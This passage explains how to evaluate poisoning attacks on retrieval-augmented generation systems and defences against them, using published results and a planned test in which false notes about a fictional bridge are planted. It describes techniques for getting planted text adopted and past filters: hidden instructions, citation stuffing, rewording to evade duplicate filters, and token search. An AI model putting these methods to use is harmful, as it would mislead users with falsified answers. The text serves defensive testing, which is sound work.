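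An evaluation also has to run the defended system on every question, including those on which the attack failed without the defence. InceptionRAG's "bypass rate" covers only questions on which the attack succeeded without a defence. Applied to Dahal and Xiong's string-matching results for TrustRAG, it would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, and a reader would conclude that the defence stopped a third of the attacks. It would leave out every attack that succeeded only with the defence in place, including the six that Dahal and Xiong confirmed by reading the answers.

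Clean accuracy can be harder to judge than adoption. On 200 ordinary HotpotQA questions, Dahal and Xiong's judge could not classify 147 of TrustRAG's answers as correct or incorrect. These were often long explanations, while the reference answers were a few words. Dahal and Xiong therefore leave open whether TrustRAG preserves the quality of ordinary answers.

The false-rejection rate is the share of legitimate documents that a defence removes. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines it, under the name false positive rate, as

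$$\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

where $FP$ is the number of legitimate texts that the defence wrongly flags and $TN$ is the number it correctly leaves alone. A low rate per page can still affect many questions. If a filter wrongly removes 0.6% of pages, independently of one another, about 6% of questions will lose at least one of their ten legitimate pages. Zhou and colleagues also warn that an average can hide a filter's repeated rejection of one publisher. For the bridge system, rejecting the city archive every time would do more damage than the average suggests.

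The false-rejection rate also differs from the share of rejected pages that are legitimate. Yin and colleagues trained a small detector and first tested it on equal numbers of attacked and clean pages. About 3% of the pages it flagged were clean. When they tested it with nine clean pages for every attacked one, that share rose to about 29%, which they attribute to the larger proportion of clean pages. The share would probably be even higher in a real corpus, as with the filter on references.

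Refusals need to be counted separately because some detectors make the system refuse to answer whenever the retrieved passages look suspicious. Dahal and Xiong tested one that looks for an unusual gap between the passages' retrieval scores, set to refuse about 1% of ordinary questions. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, it stopped 59 of the 60 responses containing the attacker's answer. With five, it stopped none of 96, because planted passages filled the whole context and no longer stood out from legitimate ones.

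## Comparing an attack with a strong baseline

Nobody can say whether an attack success rate of 30% is high without comparing it with something. Researchers use the word "baseline" for three different comparisons:

| Compare the attack with | What changes | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same system with nothing planted | The planted text | Whether the planted text caused the wrong answers |
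| The same attack on a well-defended system | The defences | Whether a careful operator needs to worry about it |
| The best known attack with the same budget | The attack | Whether the new attack improves on what attackers already had |

Whether an attack does well can depend on what it is compared with. For example, an attack might cause many wrong answers on an undefended system and still do worse than an older attack that needs fewer resources.

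Some researchers account for the clean run when they choose their questions. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) drew 500 questions from each dataset, dropped those where the clean system already gave the attacker's answer, and sampled 100 of the rest. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) kept only questions that the clean system answered correctly. Both rules bring the clean rate close to zero, so the success rate needs little correction. But the second rule also drops questions for which the system had no good evidence, where a planted note would probably succeed most often.

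### What an ordinary reranker does to published attacks

Many published success rates come from systems that pass the retriever's top results straight to the generator. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added a reranker that they had trained only on harmless documents. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, success rates fell sharply:

| Attack | Without the reranker | With the reranker |
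|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt injection | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| Disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% |

CorruptRAG's template was the strongest of these attacks on the bare system but almost the weakest on the system with a reranker, where the disinformation attack rose from last place to second. A tester who used only the bare system to rank the attacks would therefore prepare for the wrong one if the deployed system had a reranker.

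The reranker also raised accuracy in the clean run from 33.4% to 37.4%. Part of the protection probably comes from appending the user's question to every candidate passage before reranking, as Yang and colleagues did. This cancels the advantage of a planted note that already contains the question. An operator who installs a reranker without this step may get less protection.

Yang and colleagues then designed an attack for systems with a reranker. A language model writes a confident note that immediately gives the false answer and stays on the subject. A search, which requires the reranker's parameters, then changes about 1% of the note's characters to raise its score. According to the abstract, the attack remains strong even with one planted document.

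### Building the defended system

Source admission comes before reranking and can stop a planted note before any search happens. The operator of the bridge system might accept pages only from listed archives, libraries and newspapers, and hold everything else for review. This reduces coverage, because a local historian's accurate page would have to wait, and it cannot stop an attacker who edits a page on a listed site. A tester can include this layer in a test on a private copy by assigning each note a publisher and applying the admission rule before building the index.

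After reranking, the operator can change how the generator reads the passages. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes InstructRAG as a method in which a model writes explanations of which documents support a known answer and which are irrelevant or misleading. The generator then sees these explanations as examples or is trained on them. Zhurekbay and colleagues describe InstructRAG more simply, as instructions in the prompt to be sceptical. Results reported for "InstructRAG" in two papers may therefore come from different methods.

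AstuteRAG first prompts the model to write down relevant information from its training. The model then combines this with the retrieved passages, labelling each piece with its source. It groups the pieces that agree, identifies conflicts and chooses the answer that seems most reliable. This can help with questions about a real bridge but not about the fictional Ostrel Bridge, because a guess would only add another unreliable source.

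ShieldRAG, the defence that Wei and colleagues propose, looks for further evidence before it answers:

1. It removes passages whose keyword score is unusually low or unusually high, because a very high score may mean that someone copied the question.
2. It answers the question from each remaining passage separately, which might give 1927 from some and 1931 from others.
3. It writes a new search query for each candidate answer and searches again, leaving out the passages it has just used.
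4. The model extracts the well-supported claims from the new passages and weighs them against its own knowledge to write the final answer.

Excluding the first search's passages from the second search keeps the same planted notes from being used to confirm their own claims. But if the only two pages that give 1927 appear in the first search, the bridge system may find no genuine evidence in the second. The published procedure also excludes only passages that passed the first filter, so the second search can retrieve a planted note that the filter rejected.

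Wei and colleagues tested these defences against what they call mixed poisoning, in which each planted document comes from one of three attacks chosen at random. This makes the documents less alike. RobustRAG takes a vote among passages, and TrustRAG looks for clusters of similar ones. The table gives their results for 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset with Llama 3.1 8B.

| System | Correct, nothing planted | Correct, five planted | Attack success, one planted | Attack success, five planted | Model calls | Running time |
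|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79% | 30% | 22% | 64% | 1 | 1.0× |
| InstructRAG | 26% | 9% | 12% | 50% | 1 | 2.0× |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 29% | 15% | 58% | 11 | 3.4× |
| AstuteRAG | 80% | 64% | 4% | 20% | 2 | 1.6× |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 68% | 3% | 13% | 3 | 2.0× |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 77% | 3% | 5% | 9 | 4.9× |

ShieldRAG had the highest accuracy in every poisoned setting on all three benchmarks. With five planted documents, it cut the attack success rate from 88% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 66% to 10% on MS-MARCO. The 14% may be slightly low by chance, since three further HotpotQA runs with different combinations of planted documents gave 17%, 19% and 20%. AstuteRAG did much worse in those three runs, at 43% to 51%.

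These results omit a simple baseline, the model answering without any documents, which would be immune to poisoning. Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of the same questions from Natural Questions correctly this way, compared with 77% for ShieldRAG with five planted documents. On HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, the model scored 56% and 82% from memory, compared with 57% and 80% for ShieldRAG under attack. Benchmarks full of well-known facts therefore make a defence that uses the model's memory look better than it would be on private or recent documents. Questions about fictional buildings avoid this problem.

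The experiments tested each defence separately, so their effects cannot be added up. A sceptical prompt may contribute nothing if the reranker has already removed the notes it would have caught. To find out what a layer adds to the full system, the tester has to remove that layer and rerun the test.

### Comparing defences at the same false-rejection rate

Most filters score each passage and reject those above a threshold. The operator can make almost any filter catch more attacks by lowering the threshold, but the filter will then also reject more genuine passages. One filter can therefore look better than another only because its designers set a stricter threshold.

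Suppose, with invented numbers, that filter A catches 90% of planted notes and rejects 10% of genuine pages, while filter B catches 70% and rejects 1%. Filter A looks stronger. The tester then raises A's threshold until it also rejects only 1% of genuine pages, and finds that it now catches 60%. If the attacker plants three notes and the filter catches each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

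$$1-0.6^3\approx78\%\ \text{for A},\qquad 1-0.7^3\approx66\%\ \text{for B}$$

B is better for an operator who can tolerate rejecting 1% of genuine pages. A might still be better at a 10% rejection rate, so the tester should choose the rate first and then set both thresholds on separate data.

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG have no such threshold, so the nearest equivalent is to compare accuracy and refusals in the clean run. In Wei and colleagues' test with the small model, InstructRAG cut attack success from 22% to 12% with one planted document, but its clean accuracy was only 26%. The attack success rate alone would have shown an improvement, even though the system had become too inaccurate to be of much use. With GPT-4o, InstructRAG's clean accuracy on the same benchmark was 87%, so the problem was combining the method with the small model.

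### One document against five defences

DenialRAG plants one document of at most 100 words per question. The document gives the false answer, names the correct one and explains it away, and ends with an appeal to official records. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG already explained away the correct answer, although Zhurekbay and colleagues contrast DenialRAG with earlier attacks that avoid the correct answer or mention it only indirectly.

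The table shows how often DenialRAG succeeded on Natural Questions. Paraphrasing here applies only to the user's question.

| Model | No defence | Paraphrasing | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 78% | 86% | 53% | 17% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 72% | 81% | 50% | 18% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 76% | 46% | 48% | 12% | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79% | 64% | 18% | 41% | 12% | 68% |
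| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 55% | 19% | 36% | 15% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 52% | 28% | 26% | 8% | 62% |

InstructRAG barely helped the two smallest models but cut attack success by more than 30 points for each of the others. AstuteRAG worked very well with GPT-5.2 but did not help with DeepSeek. RobustRAG gave the most consistent protection, as expected when only one of five passages is planted, although attacks on HotpotQA still succeeded up to 42% of the time. Zhurekbay and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for the defended systems in this comparison, and Wei and colleagues found that RobustRAG can reduce clean accuracy substantially. The scoring also relied on string matching, which may have inflated some of the attack success rates.

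Four other attacks were also allowed one document each. Without defences, DenialRAG was the strongest attack on Mistral 7B. Direct prompt injection was strongest on GPT-5.2, where it succeeded on 92% of Natural Questions, and CorruptRAG was strongest on GPT-5.5, at 76% compared with 44% for DenialRAG. With TrustRAG added to GPT-5.2 as a defence, DenialRAG succeeded on only 36% of the questions but direct injection succeeded on 76%, so an operator who tested only the newest attack would have thought TrustRAG much safer than it was.

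Results for a rival attack can also depend on who runs it. When Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptRAG, their own attack, the rewritten version succeeded on 85% of Natural Questions with GPT-4o. Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 44% with the same model and benchmark, also using one planted document. The two groups used different samples of questions and may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not show that either made a mistake. To compare a new attack with an old one, the tester therefore has to run both on the same system rather than copy the old score from another paper.

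### Thirteen attacks on one benchmark

Zhang, Xin and colleagues' benchmark compares 13 attacks and seven defences under common conditions. It starts from five question-answering datasets and makes two harder versions of each, adding either five or 30 correct texts to the corpus for every target question. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, success rates were:

| Attack | Original corpus | Five correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
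|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Prompt injection, white-box | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 20% |

The two versions of CorruptRAG look equally good on the original corpus, but adding five correct texts produces a 36-point gap between them. The original corpus was too easy to attack for the difference to show.

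An operator who collected more genuine pages would get less protection than the added texts provide. A language model wrote the added texts, and each begins with the exact target question, which helps it outrank the planted texts. Few real pages about the Ostrel Bridge would begin with the user's exact words.

The benchmark also shows how the number of planted documents can change which defence looks best. It evidently plants five per question, since its perfect retrieval scores would otherwise be impossible. Here are its results for PoisonedRAG beside those from Zhurekbay and colleagues' single-document test, both with GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions:

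| Defence | Five planted documents | One planted document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 49% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 48% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 21% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 21% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 13% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 43% |

TrustRAG was the best defence against five attack documents but one of the worst against one, because it relies on detecting clusters and a single document doesn't form one. The two tests used different questions and scoring, but those differences probably don't explain such a large reversal.

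An attack budget should also include the model that writes the planted text. PoisonedRAG's success rate rose from 62% to 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote the texts instead of GPT-4o mini. The researchers estimated a cost of about $10 per dataset with GPT-4o mini and $96 with GPT-4.1, and used GPT-4o mini throughout. That was reasonable for a benchmark with 15 datasets, but the extra cost would be negligible for an attacker interested in one bridge.

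### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a defence

Testers often measure a defence by running a published list of attacks against it. The designers of the defence may have used the same list, or a similar one, to choose their training examples and thresholds. Averaging over the list also gives every attack equal weight, whereas an attacker can keep using whichever one works. If two attacks out of 100 always succeed and the rest always fail, the average success rate is 2%, but an attacker who finds either of the two can succeed every time.

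Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with attacks adapted to each defence. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. The 12 included spotlighting, StruQ, DataSentinel and a later model in the SecAlign family, so the low rates in their original papers do not show that they protect against a determined attacker. In one subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while people found a successful attack in every scenario.

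Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power and, in some tests, access to a detector's confidence score. They wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how often an attacker with three notes and no feedback would succeed. They did not test InstructRAG, AstuteRAG, ShieldRAG or the other defences against false documents. Their results are a strong reason to test those defences adaptively, but they do not predict the outcome.

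Wei and colleagues ran one adaptive test on ShieldRAG. The attacker knew the retriever and the filter's thresholds, and had up to ten attempts per question to rewrite five planted documents so that their keyword scores fell in the accepted range. The average number of planted documents that survived the first filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27. Attack success rose from 20% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 56% to 51%. The loss is modest, but the attacker adapted only to the filter. Wei and colleagues did not test an attacker who could learn from the final answers or plant documents for the second search.

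### Letting software search for stronger attacks

Writing a new attack by hand for every defence takes skill and time. Automated search can do part of this work by repeatedly changing a text and keeping the changes that bring the system closer to giving the answer the attacker wants.

*FlashRT* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for one kind of search. The tester needs the generator's parameters and the other passages in its context. The method adds 30 tokens before a planted text and 30 after it, then adjusts them to make the false answer more probable. Earlier tools recomputed nearly everything after each change, whereas FlashRT recomputes only the parts of the context that most affect the answer. It also uses a sample of the context to estimate which changes are promising.

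On 50 questions from Natural Questions, with 100 retrieved passages each, PoisonedRAG's unmodified text succeeded 48% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. FlashRT's search raised the rate to 100%, taking about 489 seconds per question and using 30 gigabytes of graphics memory. The best earlier tool reached the same rate in 1,387 seconds with 86 gigabytes. For the 200 fictional buildings, FlashRT would need about 27 hours of computing, compared with 77 for the earlier tool.

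The search also succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection. On three long-document benchmarks, a standard injection succeeded at most 6% of the time, while FlashRT succeeded between 72% and 96% of the time. A tester who used only the standard injection would have concluded that the model was almost safe.

These rates measure only adoption, because the researchers placed the text directly in the context. The added tokens might make a note harder to retrieve, and a perplexity filter might catch them. An attacker with insert-only access also cannot see the other passages. FlashRT therefore shows how badly the generator can fail but does not measure how often the full system would fail.

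Singh, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, looked at whether automated search finds anything new. MIRROR keeps a memory of successful attacks and uses it to choose promising kinds of change, but rejects any candidate that exactly matches a known attack. Each method could query the target system up to eight times per case. For text poisoning, the results over 100 cases were:

| Method | Success rate | Success rate without copies of known attacks |
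|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | 79% | 79% |
| PAIR | 77% | 7% |
| TAP | 72% | 6% |
| Fresh prompts, no search | 63% | 63% |
| MIRROR | 47% | 47% |

PAIR and TAP both refine attacks with a language model. Here they mostly returned attacks from the collection they started with. Such copies still show that a system is vulnerable, but they are little evidence of how it would perform once its operator had blocked the known attacks.

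MIRROR did worse on text than asking a model for fresh prompts. Its advantage was that it also worked on poisoned images (76%, against 52% for the best alternative) and on attacks that change which tool an agent uses (97% against 86%). Unlike in the bridge case, the researchers kept the poisoned passage fixed in the text test and let the search change the user's question, which someone who can only plant documents cannot do. The limit of eight queries excludes calls to the models that write and judge the attacks, so a tester should count those too.

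### Eight conditions for the bridge system

The tester can now test whether hidden instructions, added citations and rewording work better than a plain false passage. Each can be present or absent, which gives $2\times2\times2=8$ conditions. A ninth run, with nothing planted, measures the clean rate.

In the plain condition, the tester publishes the same false note, with the wrong date and a plausible reason for it, on three apparently separate sites. In the other conditions, the tester adds an instruction to answer with that date, adds references that do not support it, rewords two of the copies, or combines these changes. The publishers stay the same throughout, so the rewording condition tests only the effect of the wording.

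Every condition gets three notes of 100 words, the same writing model and the same number of drafts. When a note has no references or instruction, neutral sentences about the city fill the space so that length doesn't affect retrieval. The plain note needs as much work as the others. If the tester writes it carelessly and polishes the one with added references, any improvement may come from the polishing.

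The tester uses 100 fictional buildings to develop the notes and set the defences' thresholds, then freezes the procedures and runs them once on 200 other buildings. If the attacker may adapt to the defences, the tester also adapts the attack using only the first 100. The tester sets the rule for success before the final run.

Some wrong dates are more believable than others. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which studies several attackers targeting the same question, reduced this variation by generating eight plausible wrong answers per question and checking by hand that they were about equally hard to pass off as true. The bridge test can draw one wrong date at random from such a list and use it in all eight conditions.

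The tester does every run on both an undefended system and a defended one. The defended system needs a near-duplicate filter and an injection detector in addition to the layers described above, so that it has a defence designed for each family of attack. Nine runs on 200 buildings produce 1,800 answers per system. If the defended system uses ShieldRAG, which makes nine model calls per question, its 1,800 answers require about 16,200 calls.

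### Whether stuffing or laundering adds anything

The numbers below are invented to show how to read such a test:

| Instruction | Citations | Rewording | Success, bare system | Success, defended system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 60% | 20% |
| Yes | No | No | 65% | 10% |
| No | Yes | No | 62% | 21% |
| No | No | Yes | 59% | 35% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 66% | 10% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 65% | 15% |
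| No | Yes | Yes | 61% | 37% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 66% | 16% |

On the defended system, the plain note achieved 20%, rewording alone achieved 35%, and rewording with citations achieved 37%, so the citations account for at most a couple of points. A tester who ran only the clean system and the notes with both changes could not see this, and might report that "citation stuffing and paraphrase laundering" achieved 37%.

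The other rows help to check this. Let $y_{icr}$ be the success rate, where $i$, $c$ and $r$ are 1 if the notes contain an instruction, citations or rewording, and 0 if they do not. The average effect of citations is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i,r}\big(y_{i1r}-y_{i0r}\big)$$

On the defended system, the four differences are 1, 0, 2 and 1 points, averaging 1 point. The same calculation gives 10.5 points for rewording and −15.5 for the instruction. But averages can hide how these changes interact. Rewording adds 15 points to the plain note but only 5 to a note with an instruction, presumably because the injection detector removes most notes with instructions however the attacker words them.

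Since every condition uses the same 200 buildings, the tester can compare results building by building. If the attack succeeds on $u$ buildings only with the change and on $v$ only without it, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$\frac{u-v}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{u+v-\frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that adding citations to the plain note gains 12 buildings and loses 10. The difference is 1 point, with an interval from about −4 to 6, so there is no clear evidence of a benefit, but a small one is still possible. Narrowing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 1,050 buildings. If rewording gains 38 buildings and loses 8, the difference is 15 points, with an interval from about 9 to 21, which is good evidence that rewording helps against this defended system.

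Zhurekbay and colleagues ran a partial version of this test on DenialRAG. When they removed the denial of the correct answer, so that the note only asserted the false one, average success over three benchmarks fell by 17.1 points. When they kept a one-sentence denial but removed the longer explanation and the closing appeal to records, success fell by only 3 to 7 points. The appeal to records can account for only part of that small drop, which agrees with the weak effect of references in earlier experiments. They did not remove the appeal separately, so its own effect is unknown.

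The eight-condition test can also show how a change works. In the invented results, rewording helps the attack on the defended system but has no effect on the bare one, probably because the near-duplicate filter reduces three identical notes to one but lets reworded notes through. To check this, the tester counts how many planted notes reach the generator in each condition, then runs the plain and reworded notes again with the duplicate filter off. If the advantage disappears, rewording helped the notes get past the filter and did not make the model more likely to rely on them.
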